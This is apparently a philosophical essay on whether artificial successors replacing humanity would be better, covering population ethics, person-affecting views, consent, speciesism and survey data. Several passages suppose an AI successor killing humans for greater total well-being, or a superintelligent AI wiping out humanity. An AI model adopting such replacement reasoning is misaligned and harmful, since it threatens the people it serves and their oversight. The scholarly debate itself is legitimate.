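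A ranks last on all three views. B and C tie on the total view, but B ranks first on the average and critical-level views because C divides the same total among 3 billion more individuals. This lowers C's average, and a critical level of 40 subtracts 40 for each additional individual, which puts C 120 billion below B. B also ranks first on variable-value views, on which each extra life adds less value as the population grows.

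The average view's case for B is hard to accept. If every human in C vanished and their land stood empty, the average would rise from 77.7 to 80, even though no successor would be better off. On the same view, a world containing only one successor, at 81, would be better still.

Critical-level views have a similar problem. If the critical level were 60, humans at 50 would make the world worse by existing, even if they were glad to be alive. If the level were 40, adding 100 billion successors at 39 would be worse than adding 1 billion in agony at −50, because the first would subtract 100 billion from the world's value and the second only 90 billion. Philosophers call this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

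The total view has its own difficulty, which Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Ten trillion successors with lives barely worth living, at a well-being of 1 each, would have a total well-being of 10,000 billion, so they ought to replace the happy successors of world B, just as mice should have replaced humans. *Population Ethics* explains that defenders of the total view have two replies: people cannot really imagine such large numbers, and a life barely worth living is still a good one. Greaves describes several proofs that no theory can satisfy every condition that most people find compelling, so a flaw in one view does not show that a rival is right.

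The average view also looks different once it includes everyone who has ever lived. If past humans and animals vastly outnumber everyone in the three worlds, adding someone raises the overall average only if they are better off than the average of that earlier population. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many views that don't simply add up well-being then agree with some view that does. In this case, the average view behaves like a critical-level view with α set at the past average. B still beats C if that average is positive. But if the average is negative because most wild animals have had miserable lives, C beats B, since C's larger population raises the average more.

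### When replacement would beat coexistence

Worlds B and C have equal totals because of how many successors the humans displace. Let *n* be the number of successors, in billions, that the resources of 8 billion humans would sustain. Replacing the humans would then add 80*n* billion to total well-being and remove 400 billion, so replacement beats coexistence on the total view only if

80*n* > 400, or *n* > 5.

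In the example, *n* is exactly 5. Replacement lowers total well-being if each successor needs more than 1.6 times the resources of a human. With a critical level of 40, the condition is 40*n* > 80, so the break-even is 2 billion successors. On the average view there is no break-even, because removing the humans raises the average even if *n* is zero.

Shiller's premise 3 therefore requires successors to have better lives and to need few enough resources. Digital minds might easily meet the second condition. If each needed a hundredth of the resources a human needs, *n* would be 800, and keeping 8 billion humans would produce 400 billion units of well-being while preventing 64,000 billion. However, only resources that both groups can use should count towards *n*. If machines did better in space, as Gregory Stock suggests, humans on Earth might displace very few of them.

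Some philosophers replace the critical level with a range. An extra life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either. Suppose the range runs from 40 to 60 and *n* is only 1. Keeping the humans would be better with a critical level of 40, and replacing them would be better with a level of 60, so neither outcome is better overall. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* raises the serious objection that, on such views, lives with nothing good or bad in them could neutralise any amount of good or bad elsewhere.

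### Beings who would not otherwise exist

All the views so far count the good in the successors' lives as a reason to prefer B to A, but many people doubt that it is one. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Person-affecting views turn this thought into a rule that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Most versions add that it is better only if it is better for someone.

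Suppose successors kill the 8 billion humans of world A and then fill world B. This is terrible for the humans. On the usual view, it is not better for the successors, because they would not have existed in A and so would have had no level of well-being there to improve on. So on this view only the humans' loss counts, however many successors there are.

The verdict on a person-affecting view changes if humans are replaced because they stop having children. The 8 billion people of world A are then future people who never exist in B, so B isn't worse for them. Apart from any harm to the last generations, the view gives no reason to object to this kind of replacement.

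Such views face the non-identity problem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so even a small delay in conception would probably have led to someone else's birth. Few people alive today would exist if nobody had invented the railway. Parfit imagined a community that uses up its natural resources, which greatly lowers the quality of life of people living more than two centuries later. Those people would never have been born if the community had conserved its resources. The policy harms none of them as long as their lives are worth living, yet it was surely a bad policy.

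The same thing could happen with successors. Suppose designers can, with the same effort, create either 100 billion successors with well-being at 80 or 100 billion different ones with well-being at 10. Neither choice is worse for anyone, so the person-affecting rule gives no reason to prefer the first. A rule that does not distinguish between these outcomes is a poor guide to whether the successors' well-being matters in world B.

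Greaves examines several attempts to repair the rule. Presentism counts only those who exist now, so it is indifferent between future successors in bliss and future successors in torment. Actualism also counts those who will actually exist in the future, but which successors those are depends on what the designers choose. Whether they make the successors at 10 or the successors at 80, actualism implies that they made the better choice. Another version counts only those who will exist whatever anyone chooses, but its ranking of two options can change when a third becomes available.

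The view that adding successors leaves a world exactly as good as before is also hard to defend. John Broome's argument against it applies to world C. If adding 95 billion successors at 80 left world A exactly as good, so would adding the same 95 billion at 20. The two enlarged worlds would then be equally good, even though the second is worse for every successor.

These objections do not mean that creating a life matters as much as saving one. McMahan notes that Parfit's cases compare outcomes with the same number of people, whereas killing someone to replace them involves creating a person rather than nobody. Rescuing a 20-year-old who will live to 80 provides sixty years of life, and so does creating someone who will live to 60, but few people think we have equally strong reasons to do each. McMahan believes there is some reason to create happy people but a much stronger one to protect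 those who already have an interest in living.

Large numbers can still outweigh this difference. If well-being in a newly created life counted for a tenth as much, the 8,000 billion in world B would count for 800 billion, still twice what the humans lost. McMahan recognises the problem and relies on constraints against killing, which concern the act rather than the outcome.

Someone unsure which view is right could weight each by how likely they think it is. Suppose they give the total view a 5% chance and a person-affecting view 95%, and that replacement would involve killing everyone. The total view favours B over A by 7,600 billion, and the person-affecting view favours A over B by 400 billion. After weighting, both figures are 380 billion, so A and B tie. With ten times as many successors, B would win easily. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that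 this method increasingly favours the total and critical-level views as the number of lives grows, even for people who think those views unlikely.

That may be a reason to distrust the method, which also assumes that a unit of well-being means the same on both views. Even if the method is right, it supports creating successors rather than removing humans, because the total view is indifferent between B and C while the person-affecting view strongly favours C.

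### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short. On equivalence views, nothing else about human extinction could be bad, while on further-loss views the absence of humans afterwards would also be bad. Pro-extinctionists think this absence would be better than humanity's continued existence, though most condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

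On an equivalence view, which Torres holds with some qualifications, being extinct is not bad, whether or not humans have successors. Successors could still affect how bad the process of going extinct is. Torres argues that people who knew they were the last generation might feel a despair that no ordinary disaster causes. Believing that successors would carry on their work might comfort them, as Shiller hopes, or watching those successors prosper might make the despair worse.

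On a further-loss view, successors could make up for some losses but not others. If the loss is future happiness, the 100 billion successors of world B more than replace it. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", but a utilitarian like him would have much less reason to object if happier beings followed. If the loss is that nobody would finish a complete theory of the universe, successors could finish it. If the loss is that there would be no moral agents in the universe, successors would need to be moral agents, not just skilful. If the loss is that nobody would remember the dead, successors would have to care enough to remember them.

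Some writers define "humanity" so broadly that replacement would not count as extinction. Nick Bostrom has used the word to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth, which would include a machine that had killed every human. Two people who agree that humanity must not go extinct may therefore disagree about whether world B is a catastrophe.

Whether pro-extinctionists should welcome replacement depends on why they want humans gone. David Benatar holds that coming into existence is always a harm, because the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. If that applies to artificial beings too, creating 100 billion successors would be a much larger harm than creating 8 billion humans, unless the successors never suffered at all. For those who want humans gone for the sake of the rest of nature, the answer depends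 on what the successors would do to it. Shiller's view would not reassure them, because he finds it about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth as that they should replace humans. Doing so would end the suffering of wild animals and free resources for artificial beings.

### Whether successors would have well-being at all

The figure of 80 for each successor assumes that their lives can go well for them. If they have no experiences, hedonists must put it at 0. Shiller calls it very reasonable to doubt that they would have experiences, and especially to doubt that anyone could ever know. But he argues briefly that if engineers could reproduce what neurons do, they could build beings that act as people do, through similar processes, and there would then be considerable pressure to think that these beings feel what people feel. This argument is stronger for successors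 built like brains than for machines that behave like people but work quite differently.

Let *p* be the probability that the successors have experiences, and suppose that their well-being is 80 if they do and 0 if they don't. The expected totals are 400 billion for A, 8,000*p* billion for B, and 400 + 7,600*p* billion for C:

| Probability that successors have experiences | World A | World B | World C |
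|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 50% | 400 | 4,000 | 4,200 |
| 10% | 400 | 800 | 1,160 |
| 1% | 400 | 80 | 476 |

B is better than A whenever *p* is above 5%, but C is better than B if there is any doubt that the successors can feel. Even someone who cares about average well-being and counts a world without experience as 0 should prefer B to C only if they are more than about 95.5% sure that the successors can feel.

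This doubt also raises the break-even number of successors. On the total view, replacement beats coexistence only if *n* is greater than 5/*p*, which means more than 10 billion successors if *p* is 50% and more than 50 billion if *p* is 10%. But if each successor needed very few resources, there could still be enough of them. If *n* were 800, a 1% chance that they have experiences would be more than enough.

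The successors would probably share a design, so either most of them would feel something or almost none would. At even odds, world B is as likely to contain no well-being at all as to contain 8,000 billion, and its expected value does not show this spread. If people might learn more about consciousness later, they have a good reason to keep humans around in the meantime, because they could still choose replacement later but could not easily undo it.

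Successors might also suffer. Suppose they have a 60% chance of a well-being of 80, a 20% chance of feeling nothing and a 20% chance of −80. Each then has an expected well-being of 32, so the expected total is 3,200 billion in B and 3,440 billion in C. If misery were more likely than happiness, world A would be best.

Some theories of well-being don't require experience. They hold that a life goes well if the being gets what it wants, and an unfeeling machine might want things in a minimal sense. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have proposed creating artificial successors as insurance in case humanity dies out anyway. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their proposal, considers what such a future would be worth if the successors had no consciousness. As insurance, the successors would only need to be better than an empty planet, not better than humans, and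 a small chance of happiness might be enough if there were no comparable risk of misery.

### What a sum of well-being leaves out

Greaves points out that population ethicists usually hold other values fixed, such as shared culture or whether people get what they deserve. The total view therefore ranks worlds B and C as equally good only if well-being is all that matters or the worlds are otherwise alike. They clearly differ, since C contains two kinds of people and B only one.

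Shiller considers the objection that humans add to the variety of the world. He replies that designers could make artificial beings far more varied than humans are, and that humans have themselves destroyed much natural variety. He also suggests that a "token number" of humans could live on in small communities. With this suggestion he is no longer defending replacement, because humans would coexist with their successors, though on very unequal terms.

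Others agree with G. E. Moore that love, knowledge and beauty have value apart from the pleasure they give. Singer imagines one universe whose only sentient inhabitants are happy sheep, and another whose people love one another, make discoveries and write music as good as Mozart's. A hedonist would have to prefer the sheep if they had the greater surplus of pleasure over pain. Someone who valued love and music for their own sake could disagree. This argument is weaker against replacing humans with successors, who on Shiller's first premise could also fall in love and write novels.

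A thing's history is harder to reproduce than its other qualities. A perfect copy of a medieval cathedral may be just as beautiful, but nobody prayed in it eight hundred years ago. Successors could likewise continue human music and science without being descended from the people who began them. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last, which would explain why the prospect of a better substitute doesn't always console us. *Why I am not a successionist* instead appeals to a preference for one's own kind, which concerns what people may favour rather than which world is better.

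If history does count, it must outweigh a large loss of well-being to justify keeping all 8 billion humans. When *n* is 800, the net loss is 63,600 billion units, or 159 times the well-being those humans enjoy. Few people who cared about the successors' happiness would think human history outweighs that. But a million humans could keep human languages and traditions alive with only one eight-thousandth of the resources. The value of history is therefore a much better reason to preserve some humans than to preserve billions of them.

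## Whether anyone may bring about or accept the replacement of humanity

Suppose a world of successors would be better than one with humans, even after counting everything of value that would disappear with humans. Whether anyone may bring that world about would still depend on how they did it. Someone could kill every human and put successors in their place. Everyone could freely decide not to have children, which is roughly what Derek Shiller proposed. Or people could gradually alter themselves and their children until nobody was human. The people affected would have very different complaints in each case.

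### Killing everyone and starting again

Negative utilitarians hold that the only duty is to minimise suffering. Critics have objected since the 1950s that this would make it right to kill every sentient being painlessly, because the dead don't suffer. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, answers that traditional utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being after subtracting suffering, face a similar problem. His main case, which he calls Suboptimal Earth, leads to this argument:

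1. Someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with other beings, such as sentient machines.
2. The future would then contain more well-being in total, though perhaps only slightly more.
3. On traditional utilitarianism, an act is right if no alternative would lead to a greater total.
4. So if no alternative would do better, it would be right to kill and replace everyone.

Anyone who finds the conclusion monstrous has a reason to reject premise 3. Under this argument, it would be right to kill even humans living in a paradise if their replacements would be slightly happier. The new world could even contain more suffering. To use invented numbers, the present world might have 500 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, and the new one 1,000 of happiness and 590 of suffering. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 400 to 410, so a traditional utilitarian should favour the killing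 even though suffering would increase nearly sixfold.

A utilitarian could accept the conclusion and try to make it more appealing. Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of humans stepping aside for wiser and happier beings, and eventually for a sky full of blissful robots. But as far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never favoured killing anyone to bring this about, and his vision is just as attractive if humans leave peacefully. Knutsson also points out that people find killing easiest to justify when it prevents something bad, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, and that killing to make room for extra happiness is much harder to defend.

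A more common reply is that killing everyone would almost never have the best results in practice. The killer might fail, or might unleash machines that filled the universe with suffering. People who knew that a group was willing to kill them for a small gain in total well-being would have good reason to keep it out of power, so the group would usually achieve more by compromising. Knutsson accepts much of this, and thinks a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI is plausibly the best one for a traditional utilitarian. However, these reasons depend on the killer being fallible and needing other people's cooperation, so a successor that was certain of success would have much less reason to hold back.

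A utilitarian successor might not want to wait for humans to die out peacefully. If successors needed far fewer resources than humans, each further generation of humans would use resources that could have supported many more happy successors. The utilitarian successor would have to weigh that loss against whatever harm killing humans would do.

Some utilitarians reply that people get better results by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating, so a good utilitarian would train herself never to consider killing everyone. Knutsson answers that, under utilitarianism, the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results, even if she could not bring herself to do it. The training might also be a mistake for a few people, such as a dictator or the head of a large company, who could face a choice that affects vast amounts of well-being.

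Adding other values to well-being doesn't remove the problem. Someone who wants the world to contain as much beauty and happiness as possible would have to favour killing everyone if a happier and more beautiful world would follow. Ruling this out requires a constraint on killing that applies even when killing would improve the world. Most people accept such a constraint, but a strict consequentialist cannot.

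### What each person could object to

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is one account of where such constraints come from. On his view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon's parties don't bargain for their own advantage, as David Gauthier's do, so a person's objections count even if they have little bargaining power. Each objection must also be made on behalf of a single person, so a billion people who would each gain a little cannot combine their gains to outweigh one person's death.

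Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) applies this theory to four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong:

1. Millions of people who could have lived would never exist.
2. Civilisation and rational life would come to an end.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
4. They would also go through psychological traumas of several kinds.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. People who are never born cannot complain about it, because they never exist. The end of civilisation might be a great loss, but it does not by itself harm any particular person, so it can count only through its effects on people, such as despair.

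Under contractualism, killing everyone in their sleep would be wrong because each person would lose the rest of their life, even if they felt nothing. Secretly making everyone infertile also seems wrong, since many people would lose the chance to have children they badly wanted. But if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result, causing human extinction in this way would wrong no one. If the last generation did suffer, a contractualist would have to weigh their despair against the burden on anyone pressured into having children.

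Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute the claim that possible people have no complaint about never existing. They draw on Derek Parfit's idea that existing can be good for someone even if it isn't better for them than never existing. If Parfit is right, a contractualist could accept that possible people have some claim to exist, though it may be weaker than existing people's claim to be helped.

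This may not strengthen the case against replacement, because possible successors could have the same claim to exist. A successor who would live for ten thousand happy years might even have a stronger claim than a human who would live for eighty. So an argument that it is wrong to let humanity die out could also imply that it is wrong never to create its successors.

### Who could agree to it

No individual or government could consent to the killing on everyone's behalf. If 90% of people voted to let successors kill humanity, about 800 million people would have refused or been too young to vote. A majority that wants to die has no authority to have the others killed, even though majorities settle many other questions for everyone.

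Childlessness seems easier because people can each decide for themselves, but it can end humanity only if nearly everyone agrees to it for centuries. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and a population of 8 billion would fall to one person in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. But if 1% of people went on having three children per couple, and their descendants did the same, this group would start at 80 million, grow by half in each generation and pass 8 billion after twelve generations. In reality, many of the descendants would choose smaller families. But if a small minority kept refusing to die out, anyone determined to end humanity would have to force them.

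Gradual change could replace humanity without anyone agreeing to the final result. Parents might edit their children's genes to prevent heart disease, and those children might choose better memories for their own children. After a hundred such steps, there might be no humans left. Our ancestors changed from apes into humans without anyone deciding that they should.

But children cannot agree beforehand to what their parents do to them, and competition could make the parents' choice less free. If employers hired only people with enhanced memories, parents who refused enhancement would leave their children in poverty. This route is therefore easier to defend if people can refuse each change and still live well. It would then probably lead to coexistence, because some people would refuse.

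The dead also cannot consent to humanity's replacement. In a companion paper, "Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past" (2020), Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to die out could wrong earlier people who gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Artificial successors might honour some of these sacrifices, for example by continuing the work of a scientist who died for the sake of knowledge. But a soldier who died so that his village would survive probably had its children in mind.

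### Humanity as something worth keeping

The roughly eight billion people alive today will die even if humanity survives for another million years. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference extinction makes seems to be that nobody would outlive them, and asks why that matters. A utilitarian can point to the happy lives that would never begin. Other philosophers have given reasons that don't depend on adding up well-being, and it is less obvious whether successors could satisfy those reasons.

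Johann Frick, in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), argues that humanity has final value and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. His view does not require anyone to fill the planet with people, because we can cherish a thing without wanting as many examples of it as possible. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, objects that this works better for a monument than for a species. People can preserve the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes, but humans die, so she compares humanity to a forest, which survives only if somebody or something keeps planting trees. Frick can accept the comparison, since the forest needs only enough new trees to keep it going.

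Frick thinks humanity is special partly because of its capacity for language and rational thought, its response to moral reasons, its art and science, and its sense of history. Successors who inherited human culture could have all of these. Frick imagines humans living as separate generations, each starting from nothing and unaware that any earlier one had existed, and says that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. Artificial successors who read Homer and argued about Kant would preserve more of it than those humans would.

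Finneron-Burns resists this by defining humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On her definition, humanity would end if machines replaced every human, even if the machines were cultured. It would also end if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason but left their bodies alive. She recognises that anyone who insists on human bodies has to explain why they matter. She suggests that they may matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if they make no difference from the point of view of the universe. This explains why humans would want humanity to continue, but it gives a successor no reason to agree.

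In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler considers what the living would lose if they knew humanity was going to end. He asks readers to suppose that they will live to a normal old age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another case, nobody dies early, but the whole species has become infertile. He suggests that in both cases many things people now care about would come to seem pointless. A researcher might stop looking for a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop, because there would be no patients. If Scheffler is right, much of the meaning in people's lives now depends on strangers who will live after them.

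Successors could restore some of this meaning, depending on what each person's projects were about. A composer whose music would still have listeners might keep composing, and a physicist might be content to leave her unsolved problems to machines. Successors would not help the cancer researcher, since machines would not get cancer, or grandparents who wanted their family to continue. Scheffler's argument also concerns what existing people need from the future, so people raised to think of machines as their descendants might feel no loss.

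G. A. Cohen's objection is harder for successors to meet. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), he argued that we have a reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Someone who owns an old painting that she loves may refuse to have it burned and replaced with a slightly better one. If she agreed, she would be treating it merely as a container for value. Cohen thought this reason could be outweighed, but his view still conflicts with the assumption behind Suboptimal Earth that any increase in total value justifies getting rid of what already exists.

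Successors who inherited human culture could preserve cathedrals, colleges and other particular things that Cohen wanted to protect, but they could not preserve humanity itself. If humanity is one of those particular things, his argument implies that we should not replace it, even with something better. It is less clear whether the argument rules out gradual change, because a college can replace all its members and most of its rules and still be the same college. Cohen's view would also protect existing successors, so humans should not destroy a population of valuable machines just because they had thought of a better design.

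### Taking the human side

According to the philosopher Toby Handfield, the strongest reasons to prolong the species come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending it, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. Whether they could reasonably choose to prolong the species depends on whether humans may favour their own kind even when an impartial judge would not.

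In "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, Bernard Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who study human history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Some humans might be persuaded and want to help them. Williams thought the only question left to ask such people was "Which side are you on?"

Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a blog post in defence of animal experiments, applies the same question to aliens who attack out of malice. It argues that moral aliens would never experiment on a moral species. But siding with humans against malicious attackers requires no partiality, because an impartial judge would condemn the attackers too. Williams's aliens are a much better test of partiality, since they may be right about what would improve the universe.

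Williams denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans matter more or less than other beings. In *The Human Prejudice*, the University of Oregon's announcement of his lecture, he attributes the comparison with racism to a misconception that involves projecting human attitudes onto the universe. However, people can question human privilege without claiming to speak for the universe. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, points out that humans also judge from their own point of view when they conclude that they are no more important than other beings.

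Julian Savulescu replied to Williams in 2009. Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* lists several of Savulescu's objections before defending Williams against them. Savulescu objected that species membership is arbitrary, since nobody earns it, and that Williams relied on a disputable theory of reasons, on which a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. He also thought Williams had underestimated how closely favouring humans resembles racism and sexism. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) calls Savulescu's reply the most thorough attack on Williams's essay, but defends Williams's view that being human is a morally relevant fact about us.

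Favouring humans cannot be wrong merely because it is arbitrary. Nobody earns their parents, yet most people think they may save their own mother from a fire before saving a stranger. Nina Panickssery uses this comparison in "Why I am not a successionist" (2025). She agrees that a definition of moral value that required human bodies would be hard to justify. She objects to replacement simply because she prefers her own kind. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilised to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she sees no reason to treat humanity differently. She would accept very gradual improvement if each generation endorsed the next and mattered for its own sake.

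A racist could also say that he simply prefers his own kind. Williams thought there was a difference, because racists usually support their prejudice with false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "he's a human being" seems to be a reason on its own. This is not very convincing, because a racist who dropped the false claims and just said that other races were not his people would still be a racist.

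We can compare a preference for humans over their successors with racism by asking what each would allow someone to do. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's education, but he may not steal another child's kidney for her. Racism is wrong largely because people use it to justify taking things from others who have an equal claim to them. Declining to build successors takes nothing from anybody, because the successors do not exist. If they existed and could suffer, favouring humans could not justify enslaving or killing them, just as the father's love for his daughter could not justify stealing the kidney.

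That difference alone doesn't clear Panickssery's preference of the charge of racism. A man's wish that another race have fewer children is racist even though no unborn child loses anything, partly because it expresses contempt for people who are already alive and would interfere with their families. Humans who refused to build successors would not be interfering with any successor's family, though some might refuse out of contempt. The preference can therefore escape the charge if it only leads people to keep humanity going. It would be much harder to defend if a growing population of successors needed land that humans were not using.

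### Successors for a world without humans

All these objections to replacement assume that humans could otherwise have continued. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça's 2024 proposal to build successors as insurance concerns a world where they could not, because a pandemic or runaway climate change has killed everyone. No one would die or go unborn to make room for these successors. Panickssery, who rejects replacement by choice, agrees that trying to build a worthy successor makes sense if human extinction is nearly inevitable.

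In his reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Alexandre Erler considers the objection that the proposal accepts extinction too readily and that the money should go to preventing it. But he also thinks it could be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case. How to divide the money would depend on the odds. If an extra billion dollars would hardly reduce the risk of extinction, spending some of it on successors might be reasonable.

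Similar choices arise for people who don't want humanity to survive regardless of the consequences. Knutsson (2022) asks what someone may do if they think extinction would be less bad than continued existence. He defends many moderate acts, such as giving other goals priority over colonising space. Spending less than one could on humanity's survival is very different from killing people, though the difference would be less clear if people neglected a cheap and certain way to stop a deadly plague.

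The insurance might also fail if a superintelligent AI wiped out humanity, because the AI could prevent the successors from being deployed, perhaps because it wanted their computers. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might be ready in time to resist it. Erler answers that a network strong enough to resist the AI should also be able to save the humans. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the AI that killed everyone might itself be a tolerable successor. Erler thinks this unlikely, because the usual stories about such an AI involve an unconscious tool that pursues a badly chosen goal, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster.

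Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that the successors could be psychologically continuous with particular humans, sharing their memories, beliefs and desires, even if the successors felt nothing. On some theories of personal identity, those humans would then survive the extinction of their species. Erler finds the idea coherent but doubts that such a life would be worth having. He asks how many of us would want extra years as something like a sleepwalker who plays brilliant chess without being aware of it. He thinks a world of conscious successors would have much clearer value, and that the extinction could even be benign if particular humans also lived on in them.

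Successors built as insurance against human extinction could also create a new danger. If they were switched on while humans were still alive, and if they wanted the Earth, they would benefit from humanity dying out. Keeping them switched off until no humans remained would be safer, but a machine would then have to determine correctly that everyone was dead.

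## What the public and AI developers say about replacement

A voluntary replacement would need the agreement of almost everyone alive, so public opinion matters. Surveys can show how many people share a judgement and how easily a change of wording shifts it, but not whether the judgement is right. For example, a survey of European merchants in 1750 would probably have found broad approval of the slave trade.

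### How bad extinction seems

Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the wars was bigger, because the second would also end humanity's future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction about most people in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. They counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they saw a bigger difference between 80% and 100% dead than between no catastrophe and 80% dead.

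Other participants saw altered versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fourth described that future as free of war, crime and depression. The researchers questioned 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people whose most important cause was reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% worst:

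| Version | British adults | Americans | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about the public, but people's answers changed a lot when the question changed, though among Americans the difference between the sterility version and the basic version could have been chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think first of the victims and tend to overlook the future unless something draws their attention to it. Reminding people of the future may also have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for.

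None of these versions mentioned successors. In the one with the very good future, extinction also meant the loss of all human knowledge and culture, which need not happen if machines inherited them. Participants may have wanted a happy future regardless of who lived in it, or they may have wanted one for humans. A version in which happy machines carried on after the last human died would help to separate these possibilities. On the total view in population ethics, the world definitely gets better when a happy person comes into existence, but when 183 Americans rated whether it does, their average was 4.5 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint of 4.

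Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked whether it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, of 143 to 251 people each, 66% to 70% said it would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Those who said it would be good numbered only a dozen or so in each sample, and they did not necessarily favour replacement, because the question did not mention a successor.

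The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction would be bad were that it would destroy all human progress, fail our duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to those who died. Successors could preserve the progress, and a gentle replacement could avoid much of the pain. Whether successors could satisfy the duty depends on whether people would accept machines as future generations. Most participants had imagined a catastrophe full of suffering, but on average participants still thought a painless extinction would be bad.

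### Killing a few to save many

Robert Nozick's phrase "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" can also serve as a hypothesis about ordinary opinion. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) tested it in ten studies with 4,662 participants in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* describes a study in which 918 people read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals. Making a vaccine required infecting 10 healthy individuals of the same species, who would die. Each participant read about humans, pandas, dogs, squirrels, chimpanzees or pigs and rated the killing from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right).

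The average rating was 2.85 for humans and between 4.33 and 4.85 for the animals. When asked how many lives would justify killing the ten, 65% said that no number would be enough for humans, compared with 25% for pigs. These results fit the part of Nozick's phrase about humans fairly well, but not the part about animals. A utilitarian about animals should think it plainly right to kill ten pigs to save a hundred, but the average rating for pigs was less than one point above "neither right nor wrong". People seem to have the same kind of scruple about animals as about humans, but a weaker one. Another study found a faint version of it even for destroying paintings and chairs.

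The pattern also appeared when participants thought the stakes were real. The researchers told 208 students on the Oxford campus that the university was planning painful experiments on 50 infants, or on 50 young pigs, to help thousands of others of the same species. Students could give part of their £3 payment to a group opposing the research, which was fictional. They gave an average of 52p to protect the infants and 21p to protect the pigs.

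If successors felt about humans as these participants felt about pigs, they would be somewhat reluctant to sacrifice humans, but that might not help humans much, since people kill so many pigs.

Participants were less reluctant to harm animals than humans, partly because they thought animals suffered less and were less intelligent. But Caviola and colleagues found that the difference persisted even when the researchers described the animals as having greater cognitive capacity than some humans. So people who say that humans may use animals because humans are cleverer may not be giving their whole reason. Many would presumably still favour humans if something cleverer arrived. This weakens any appeal to common opinion in support of a successor's claim to outrank humans.

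Common opinion could still be wrong. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* describes species membership alone as seemingly morally irrelevant, which would be a reason to trust these intuitions less, although Bernard Williams would have rejected that description. The answers also depended on the format of the question. In another study, which asked participants to choose simply between right and wrong, 51% thought it right to kill 10 humans to save 100 humans, and 4% thought it right to kill 10 humans to save 100 pigs.

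### What polls ask about AI

There seems to be no direct polling on whether AI systems should replace humans. The closest recent questions are about control. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll from October 2026 in which about eight in ten American adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

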